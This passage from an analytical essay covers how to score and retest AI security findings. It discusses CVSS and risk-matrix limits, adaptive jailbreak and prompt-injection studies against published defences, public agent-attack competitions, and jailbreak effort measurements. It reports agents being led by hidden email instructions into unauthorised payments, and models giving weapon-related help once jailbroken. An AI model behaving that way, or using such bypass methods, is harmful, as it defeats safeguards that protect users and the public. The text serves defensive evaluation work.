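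### A data leak and a dangerous answer

Suppose a red team finds two flaws in a company's chatbot, neither of which takes special effort to exploit. One lets anyone on the internet download the customer database, and the other lets anyone get useful help with a biological weapon.

| Input | Data leak | Dangerous assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
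| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Integrity | None (0) | None (0) |
| Availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Impact | 3.60 | 0 |
| Base score | 7.5 (High) | 0.0 (None) |

The second flaw scores zero because the chatbot has not disclosed the company's secrets, altered its data or stopped working. An analyst might object that a safety-trained model has lost some integrity if it gives such an answer. Rating that loss as Low would raise the score to 5.3, and High would raise it to 7.5. Analysts could therefore give the same transcript three different scores, none of which would depend on what someone could do with the answer.

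The score for the leak doesn't depend on the number of victims either. It is 7.5 whether a clinic loses the records of 300 patients or an insurer loses those of 30 million. FIRST's specification lists the number of customers, monetary losses and "life or property threatened" as factors outside the scope of CVSS, which organisations should consider separately. The omission becomes a problem when someone copies the score into a risk register as if it already covered these factors.

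The High category for each impact is a more important limit than the cap at 10, because an analyst who has chosen High cannot record that the harm is a thousand times greater. If the damage does not spread, the highest possible score is 9.8, so the cap never applies. If the damage spreads, the formula is slightly different, and the worst combination comes to 10.7 before the cap.

FIRST lets organisations adjust the base score to their own circumstances. If a loss of confidentiality would probably have a "catastrophic adverse effect" on the company or people associated with it, an analyst can give confidentiality extra weight, which raises the leak's score from 7.5 to 9.3, or Critical. But the adjustment multiplies the original impact by 1.5, so it doesn't change the score of the chatbot's dangerous answer, whose impact is zero.

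CVSS also gives lower scores to attacks that take work. If the leak required measurable preparation, its complexity would be High and its score would fall to 5.9 (Medium), even though the attacker would get the same database. The six-hour attack on the email agent would probably lose points in the same way.

However, CVSS can distinguish between the email agent's failures that the label "prompt injection" grouped together. Disclosing a customer's name would be a Low loss of confidentiality and score 5.3. An unauthorised payment with serious consequences would be a High loss of integrity and score 7.5.

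### What version 4.0 added

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the scope input with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems the attack affects. It also replaced the formula with a lookup table. FIRST sorted about 15 million input combinations into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare the groups.

The new version can also account for injuries to people. According to SecurityWeek, FIRST presented this as a way to make CVSS more useful for industrial equipment and connected devices. An organisation that uses a product can select "Safety", a level above High, if a flaw could predictably cause a major injury or worse, and this can raise the score. The product's maker can also flag a safety risk, but only as a supplemental input, which never affects the score. Makers typically publish only the base score,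 so a buyer who copies it gets no adjustment for safety.

The safety level is also very broad. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, distinguishes between major injuries, a single death and multiple deaths, but CVSS gives all three the same value, however many people die. The level may not apply to the chatbot at all, since FIRST reserves it for flaws that affect a system's integrity or availability.

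A scoring scheme can make finer distinctions than this. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) maintains an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to assign a priority such as "defer" or "immediate". CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* rating has a separate "Catastrophic" level for flaws that could cause multiple deaths, an immediate public health threat or the collapse of a social system such as elections. An analyst could reasonably put the chatbot's help with a biological weapon there without deciding whether it was a loss of integrity.

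### Scores for attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined how well vulnerability scoring schemes distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o, rated every attack under four schemes: CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's Risk Rating and the older DREAD. The researchers reviewed the systems' reasoning, averaged their ratings and measured how much each scoring factor varied.

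Many inputs hardly varied across the 56 attacks. The attack vector was "Network" for 55 of them, and 53 had a proof of concept. Under DREAD, most damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing schemes are inadequate for these attacks, partly because so many inputs concern confidentiality, integrity and availability. They suggest adding attack success rates and harms such as misinformation.

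This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. An input that is the same for every attack may be accurate, since attackers do reach most chatbots over a network. Averaging three sets of ratings also tends to hide differences, and the final CVSS scores still ranged from at least 5.3 to 9.3.

Among the individual scores, an attack that extracts personal data from a model got 8.6, while "DAN", a well-known jailbreak, got 6.5. A jailbreak can produce anything from an insult to help with a weapon, but DAN received a single score for all of those outcomes. Ratings also varied by scheme. An attack that poisoned the data behind a clinical model, with breast cancer as the case study, scored 5.9 (Medium) under CVSS but was rated Critical under OWASP's Risk Rating and received the most urgent priority under SSVC.

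Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, argue that CVSS works better when analysts score a complete route through a system rather than a single technique. Their case study is a hospital assistant that reads patient records and calls other software. They mapped how an attacker could manipulate medical care, leak records or cut off access to them, and for each step they borrowed the exploitability ratings of similar known software flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi used the rating of the easiest step when the attacker could choose between steps, and that of the hardest when the attacker needed all of them. They added the impact only once, at the end.

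Many of the routes still scored about 7.5, including prompt injection that manipulated a patient's care and several ways of leaking records. The calculation is the same as for the data leak in the table above, because Nagaraja and Bahsi rated one impact High and the other two None for each goal. A wrong treatment, which could kill someone, therefore added as many points to the score as a breach of privacy.

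Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that the clustering follows from their own modelling choices, and warn readers not to treat equal scores as equal risks. They also note that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent problems such as agents stuck in loops or attacks that run up computing costs. The substitutes they used give different families of attack similar exploitability values.

They find the method more useful for comparing defences. Securing all the ways into the assistant's prompt channel reduced the exploitability of the prompt injection route from 3.89 to 1.62. By the formula above, its base score would fall from 7.5 to 5.3, which is rated "Medium". The drop fairly reflects how much harder the attack had become, but a manager who saw only the rating might not realise that a successful attack could harm the patient just as badly as before.

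### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that accounts for what an AI agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest version on 19 March as a joint publication with AIUC-1 and other OWASP projects. Spektion, a security vendor, says the score combines a CVSS 4.0 base score, a score for agent-specific risks, a threat multiplier, and a factor for mitigations already in place.

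This should help with cases like the email agent. A prompt injection flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can make payments than in one that can only summarise messages, and analysts no longer have to express the whole difference through an integrity rating. OWASP also treats the score as one input to the Measure function of NIST's framework. The results of Measure can inform decisions under the Manage function about whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

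But a score built on CVSS probably shares some of its gaps. The chatbot's dangerous answer could still start from a base score of zero, and Spektion's description doesn't suggest that AIVSS counts the people a failure could harm. The mitigation factor also makes the final score depend on how well protected an agent is as well as how much damage it could do. Spektion calls the system early-stage, so companies that adopt it now will probably see the scoring change.

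### Likelihood times severity

A CVSS base score does not include the chance that an attack will happen in a given year. Risk registers usually do include a likelihood. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment without prescribing a particular method, and many organisations use a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. They multiply the two levels and deal with the highest products first. This invented scale is fairly typical:

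| Level | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $50,000 |
| 2 | 1–10% | $50,000–$500,000 |
| 3 | 10–50% | $500,000–$5 million |
| 4 | 50–90% | $5 million–$50 million |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over $50 million |

Suppose a company learns of two problems with an AI system. One has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and the other costs $100,000 every year.

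| | Rare catastrophe | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Expected loss per year | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The matrix puts the yearly loss first, although the catastrophe has ten times the expected loss.

Part of the error comes from multiplying the levels. Each step up the loss scale represents ten times as much money but raises the level by only one. If both scales rose in tenfold steps, adding the levels would make more sense, because multiplying two quantities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Here, though, adding them would give 6 for the catastrophe and 7 for the yearly loss, which still wrongly ranks the yearly loss higher.

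The rest of the error comes from the top and bottom levels, which cover very wide ranges. A $10 billion loss gets the same severity rating, 5, as a $51 million loss. If the chance of the catastrophe rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 101, its expected loss would rise to about $99 million a year, but its risk score would still be 5, the same as for a $10,000 loss that happens every year.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

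In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. Matrices can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Two people may also rate the same hazard differently, because classifying an uncertain outcome requires judgement.

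Matrices do particularly badly when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. In one of Cox's examples, frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each of them at 0.5. A hazard is Low if both values are under 0.5, and Medium if only one is. Every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, which gives results like these:

| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
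|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every Medium hazard on this line has a lower expected loss than every Low one, so someone who followed the ratings would do worse than someone who chose at random. Cox's example shows that matrices are unreliable when mild failures are common and severe ones are rare, which is probably the usual pattern for AI systems. It doesn't prove that matrices always underrate catastrophes, because the matrix in it overrates the rare, severe hazards, whereas the company's matrix underrated one.

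Cox also shows that if a company wants every hazard it rates as high priority to be worse than every hazard it rates as low priority, it cannot give a high rating to any cell in the lowest likelihood level, even at the greatest severity. This is because that level includes probabilities close to zero. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of one cent, but it belongs in the same cell as the 1-in-10,000 chance. The company has to either rate both below high or accept some false alarms.

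Cox compared matrices with expected loss, which is hard to calculate for rare events. In the company's example, the yearly loss really is the larger problem if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, but tests can seldom measure rates that small. A figure of $1 million a year looks precise but may be little more than a guess. Expected loss can also understate a catastrophe, because a company might survive a hundred losses of $100 million spread over a century but not a single loss of $10 billion.

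### Taking catastrophes out of the matrix

Coarse scores are still useful because a team with 300 findings and a week to sort them cannot estimate the expected loss from each. The matrix never ranks a finding below one that is both less likely and less severe, and many everyday comparisons are this simple. CVSS gives vendors a common vocabulary, and FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the inputs too, so readers can see how the analyst arrived at it.

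An organisation can also adopt an override that sends any finding above a certain severity to senior management, whatever its score. Given Cox's result about the lowest likelihood level, this seems sensible, because the organisation can still use the matrix to rank ordinary findings while people individually consider those it cannot rank.

The override works only if it ignores likelihood. If management sees only findings that score 15 or more, it will never see the $10 billion loss. The threshold should be in units such as deaths or dollars, and it will often need to be well above the point where the matrix's top level begins. CERT/CC's definition of "Catastrophic" would be a reasonable starting point.

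The person who applies the rule also has to see the finding itself. Someone who receives only the words "prompt injection", or a CVSS score of 0.0, has no reason to escalate it. It would be safer to decide whether to escalate when the testers write up the finding, before anyone reduces it to a category. The product's manager probably shouldn't be the only one who decides, since they may have a launch date to meet. Whoever receives the finding needs the authority to delay that launch.

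An override that applies to nearly everything is no more useful than no override. In the study by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 47 of the 56 attacks received SSVC's most urgent priority. Managers who received so many urgent warnings would soon treat them as routine. For the email agent, a company might escalate any attack that could move more than $1 million and handle smaller payments through its normal process. It would have to check whether an attacker could repeat the smaller payments, because twenty payments of $50,000 add up to $1 million.

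A rule triggered only by findings will also miss failures too rare to appear in a test. The company can reduce this problem by applying the override to what a system can access, as well as to what it did under attack. It would then refer an email agent with no payment limit to senior management even if the agent had passed all 400 fixed tests. Senior managers could set a limit even if they found no new flaw.

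## What happens to an adaptive attack once the finding is closed?

Suppose the company with the email agent responds to the six-hour attack by training the agent on the emails that produced the payments. A tester sends the same emails again, the agent ignores them, and a compliance analyst attaches the result and marks the finding "closed". But those emails were only the end product of the attack, in which a tester read each refusal and tried something else. Nobody has asked the tester to do that again with the retrained agent.

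The corrective-action clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than this. When an organisation treats a failure as a nonconformity, it has to determine the cause, check whether similar failures exist or could occur, and review whether the correction worked. An auditor could reasonably ask what happened when someone tried a different email. However, the clause doesn't specify how to test a correction, and a failed replay of the original attack is the easiest evidence to file.

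### Three meanings of "fixed"

A record marked "closed" could mean any of the following:

| Meaning | Test that would support it | Result for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patched example | Replay the original attack | The agent ignores the emails that produced the payments |
| Patched class of attack | Try new attacks of the same type that the engineers have not seen | The agent ignores other emails with hidden payment instructions |
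| Resistance to an attacker who responds to the patch | Run fresh campaigns with testers who know what changed | Testers with at least six hours per campaign cannot obtain a payment |

A filter that blocks the exact wording of the old emails protects the company only against those emails. Training on thousands of variations might stop the whole class of attack, but a tester who knows about the training can look for something it didn't cover. Testing the fix by replaying the old emails takes minutes, while running five new six-hour campaigns takes 30 hours of a skilled tester's time, which probably explains why companies close many findings after a replay.

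Some fixes make the attacker's wording much less important. If the payment software rejects every payment that a person has not approved, it doesn't matter what an attacker persuades the agent to request by email. Engineers can test that rule the way they test any other software. An attacker might still try a different attack, such as deceiving the person who approves payments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusual in reporting all three kinds of test separately. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, so a successful jailbreak could do serious damage. When testers replayed known cyber jailbreaks, none led to a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on known jailbreaks also produced no successful exploits. But searches for new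 methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. A compliance record based only on the first two kinds of test would have shown no failures.

The searchers had an advantage over outside attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so their success doesn't show that an outsider would have found the same jailbreaks.

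### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence that static tests are a poor guide to adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence, and their software used the results of each round to improve its next attempts. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge.

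| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter that flags attacks | Protect AI Detector | Over 90% |
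| Filter that flags attacks | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| Filter that flags attacks | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filter that flags attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for tampering | Data Sentinel | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| Hidden check for tampering | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 percent success rate for a benchmark's fixed attacks. Fixed attacks from the same benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. All three results would have met a 95 percent pass criterion, and the latter two would also have met the email agent's 99 percent criterion.

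The training-based defences are the closest to what the email agent's engineer did. Nasr and colleagues compare them with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones, and training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks as the model learned. OpenAI now does something similar with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often.

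The MELON result shows most directly what happens when an attacker learns about a patch. The attack software succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time when given no information about the defence, and 95 percent of the time when given full details of how it worked. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of any defence they are attacking. A company that keeps its repair secret from the tester may get a better test result, but the repair then has to stay secret for as long as the agent is in use.

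Testing with automated attacks alone can also miss weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the search software succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since only one of several hundred people had to succeed.

The researchers tested whether attackers could break each defence, not what resources they would need. They allowed themselves a lot of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their software could see the filter's confidence score, which real attackers often can't. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71 percent doesn't prove that it is the best of the 12. The results mean that a near-zero success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence of what will happen when someone adapts, but they don't mean that a typical repair has a 90 percent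 chance of failing.

### A month of public attacks on AI agents

That study tested defences mostly from academic papers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that tested agents built on 22 leading models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. Participants saw each response immediately and could revise their attacks.

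Participants made about 1.8 million attempts. Only about 3.4 percent succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model eventually failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Averaged over user sessions, the success rate was 12.7 percent. It was 27.1 percent when participants hid instructions in outside data and 5.7 percent when they wrote to the agent directly. For prohibited actions, the category that best fits the email agent's unauthorised payment, the rates were 36.8 percent for hidden instructions and 4.2 percent for direct ones.

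The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt per behaviour produced violations for 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too. A company that has repaired every failure its own testers found may still be vulnerable to an attack developed against another company's model.

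Some attacks also worked on many behaviours with only small changes. One produced violations for 58 percent of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. If a company records each behaviour as a separate finding, it could patch and close a dozen findings without noticing that they have the same cause.

Newer models do better against attacks of this kind. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks collected in competitions during 2026. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attacks were a fixed set, and their inventors had no chance to adapt them to Astra.

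### How much work does a bypass take?

A company can record how much effort a retest took as well as whether it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. The institute had found one in every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. A pass-or-fail record would list both as failures and omit the roughly 40-fold increase in the time required.

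Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said the latest models take from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, depending on the provider. The institute also finds most systems much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology, so a time measured for one type of misuse is a poor guide to the others.

In 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it reproduces, mitigates and retests each reported jailbreak. This is a sound way to close individual findings, but AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch.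 Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the results, says AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held up better in testing before its launch. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though participants found two that worked for specific, simpler tasks. The bounty's hours can't be compared directly with AISI's hours on GPT-5.5, which came from specialists. Bounty attempts averaged 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick tries, and many participants may have repeated the same idea. The hours therefore don't show that Fable 5 was more than a hundred times as hard to break as GPT-5.5.

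Cost is another possible measure. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak methods, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend using it to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the domains tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These four results are easier to compare than hours from different teams because the models were tested with the same tools under the same conditions. But the figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from what worked found around ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

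OpenAI's multi-turn test of Astra keeps more of an attack's adaptivity. Automated attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy, and OpenAI plots how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts increases. Unlike a single rate, the curve shows how quickly protection declines as attackers persist. Astra did better than earlier models, including against attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

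All of these measures depend on the attacker's tools and knowledge. The 10-minute jailbreak used a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new method. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might need only minutes. Better software also reduces the time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, the institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically. "Six hours" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who did the work, what tools they had and what they could see.

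People can also disagree about whether a bypass has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to the model within days of its release. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, noting that the field has not agreed on one. Until it does, a record of the time to a bypass also needs to specify what the bypass let the attacker do.

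### How long does a retest stay current?

Even a thorough adaptive retest describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April 2026, and by 3 September the company had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published its documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June and for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The Fable 5.1 documentation reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but Mythos 5.1, released alongside Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

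Certification is slower, with yearly audits for ISO/IEC 42001 and some quarterly tests for AIUC-1. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 12 weeks and a company adopts each one immediately. A model tested on a random date would stay in use for another six weeks on average. The company would therefore be running a tested model about 12 percent of the time with yearly tests (6 weeks in 52) and 46 percent of the time with quarterly tests (6 weeks in 13).

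Quarterly testing is clearly better, but it would be better still for the company to test each new model before adopting it. It could keep using the old one in the meantime, if the supplier still offers it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly recommends that red teaming be cyclical, and says it is especially important after a structural change to the application. For the email agent, such a change could be access to a new payment system or a higher spending limit, even if the model stayed the same.

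Testing a system only after it changes would leave a gap, because attacks improve even when the system stays the same. An unchanged agent that withstood five campaigns in January might fail in March because someone had published a better method. Majumdar and colleagues call for continuous evaluation after release partly for this reason. Scheduled retests are therefore still useful, as long as nobody treats the schedule as a reason to postpone testing a new model.

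### The case for replaying old attacks

Replays are still worth running. Software teams routinely run regression tests to check that fixed faults have not come back, and the practice suits AI systems well. A new model may lack a fix made to the old one, and a change meant to reduce unnecessary refusals could undo it. If an old attack starts working again, the company knows immediately that something has gone wrong. Once automated, replays take so little effort that a company can run them on every update.

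0DIN, which also runs a bug bounty for AI models, describes its job as testing every model against "everything that has ever worked". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) combines regression tests, which check that all previously found jailbreaks remain covered, with a new round of red teaming that uses OpenAI's latest automated attackers.

Regression tests also cover a large group of real attackers. According to FAR.AI, some of the methods that broke the weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Someone who copies an attack from a forum and gives up when it fails is not adapting, so a patch for that attack is enough to stop them.

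One replay is rarely enough, though. If an email works half the time, a single replay has a 50 percent chance of failing even if nobody has fixed anything. Five replays in a row would all fail only about 3 percent of the time. If the agent ignores the email in 100 independent replays, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the email's success rate at about 3 percent. This limit applies only to that email and that version of the agent.

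Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had used attacker models to generate those prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so part of the gap would probably have appeared for any new model with different weaknesses. The gains in the adaptive tests are better evidence that Astra is more robust.

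A collection of old attacks loses value as a test once engineers train on it. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed tests with an attacker it had not used for training. A smaller company could similarly give engineers some of the emails from a successful campaign and keep the rest for the retest. If the agent resists the first group but still pays out on the second, the engineers have patched only the examples they were given and should keep the finding open.

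## Do compliance regimes favour common failures over catastrophic ones?

Replaying old emails appeals to a compliance team partly because anyone can check the result. Critics of AI compliance worry that when companies prefer easily checked evidence across hundreds of entries, money and attention shift towards frequent failures and away from those that could do the most damage. The criticism is plausible, but it combines three mechanisms that can operate separately and need different remedies.

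### How common failures could crowd out severe ones

Auditors need evidence that a second person can check. An auditor can rerun the email agent's 400 fixed tests overnight, but can't check the six-hour attack this way, because another tester would write different emails and might do better or worse. Fully demonstrating a severe failure may also be dangerous. A company can show an auditor the customer name its agent disclosed, but it would be unwise to hand over instructions for a weapon so that the auditor can judge whether they work.

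Dashboards count events, so unless someone adds weights, every failure counts the same, however severe, and a catastrophe that has not happened yet adds nothing to the total.

Frequent failures also produce more of both kinds of evidence. Suppose the email agent handles 120,000 emails a year. It gives a customer the wrong delivery date once in every 100 emails, costing the company $10 each time, and makes a wrongful payment of $1 million once in every million emails.

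| | Wrong delivery date | Wrongful payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events per year | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| Expected loss per year | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance of a year with no events | Practically zero | 89% |
| Expected events per year if engineers halve the rate | 600 | 0.06 |
| Expected saving per year | $6,000 | $60,000 |

An engineer who halves the rate of wrong dates can show management 600 fewer errors within a year. Halving the rate of wrongful payments saves ten times as much money on average, but the dashboard will most likely show zero wrongful payments both before and after the change. A manager whose bonus depends on the dashboard therefore has a reason to fix the dates first.

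Weighting each event by its cost would solve the counting problem, but it wouldn't help in this example, because zero events multiplied by $1 million is still zero. The need for repeatable evidence doesn't always put severe failures at a disadvantage. Once testers have found a rare failure, they may be able to reproduce it at will, which makes it excellent audit evidence. This need does disadvantage failures that nobody has found yet and those that depend on an attacker who adapts.

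Paying more attention to common failures can also be right. If each wrong date cost $200, the yearly loss would be $240,000, and fixing the dates should come first. The criticism of compliance regimes is valid only if severe failures get less attention than their expected harm warrants.

### Audit rituals and common measures

Two older works of social science explain how such a tilt could arise. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described the spread of auditing through British public life. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of the underlying work, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easier to audit. In his subtitle, Power calls audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without revealing much about the work.

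Power's argument is consistent with the need for repeatable evidence, but it implies that compliance regimes favour whatever people can document, which includes more than common failures. A company can write a procedure for preventing a biological catastrophe, and an auditor can check the signatures on it as easily as on a procedure for correcting delivery dates. If Power is right, we should expect the paperwork to cover catastrophic risks but contain little evidence about whether the safeguards work.

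*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines how people turn different qualities into one measure, such as a price or a cost-benefit ratio. This makes the qualities easier to compare but discards whatever the measure cannot express. An attack success rate, for example, can count a disclosed name and an unauthorised payment as one success each, which hides the difference in harm. Espeland and Stevens also discuss things that people refuse to put on a common scale. An organisation makes a modest refusal of this kind when it sends every potentially catastrophic finding to senior management, whatever its score in a risk matrix.

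Neither work is about AI, and neither shows that AI compliance has neglected severe failures. Showing this would require data on what people test and what regulators ask for.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether benchmarks favour some risks over others by sorting their questions under headings from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do). They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, then assembled six benchmarks with 194,955 questions.

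A team of researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that agreed with them best, labelled the full set. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These are some of the results:

| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
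|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
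| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

One question can count under several headings, so the shares for all 22 add up to about 136 percent.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the headings under the code's four main risks. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2 percent of the questions, compared with 1.7 percent for CBRN weapons, 0.8 percent for cyber offence and 0.4 percent for loss of control. These figures overstate coverage of manipulation and loss of control, and a compliance officer who saw only "88.2 percent" on a dashboard could not tell. Of the 171,846 questions counted under manipulation, only 642 test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive, and most of the others concern hallucination or bias. Under loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

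Prandi and colleagues suggest a historical explanation: people could observe bias and misinformation long before highly autonomous models existed. This is close to the third mechanism, since people write tests for the failures they see often.

### What the six benchmarks leave out

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. MMLU, the largest, supplies 59 percent of the collection. It consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects and was not designed to detect a model that evades oversight. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so the 115,700 counted here probably include the large training set distributed with it.

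MMLU also supplies more than four-fifths of the hallucination questions, because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses ignorance with fabrication. The 61.6 percent figure therefore reflects developers' use of exam-style tests more than their effort to find hallucinations.

The study left out more specialised tests. SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used, appears in its survey of company documents but not among the final six benchmarks. The study also excluded coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although some might have counted towards automated AI research or tool use.

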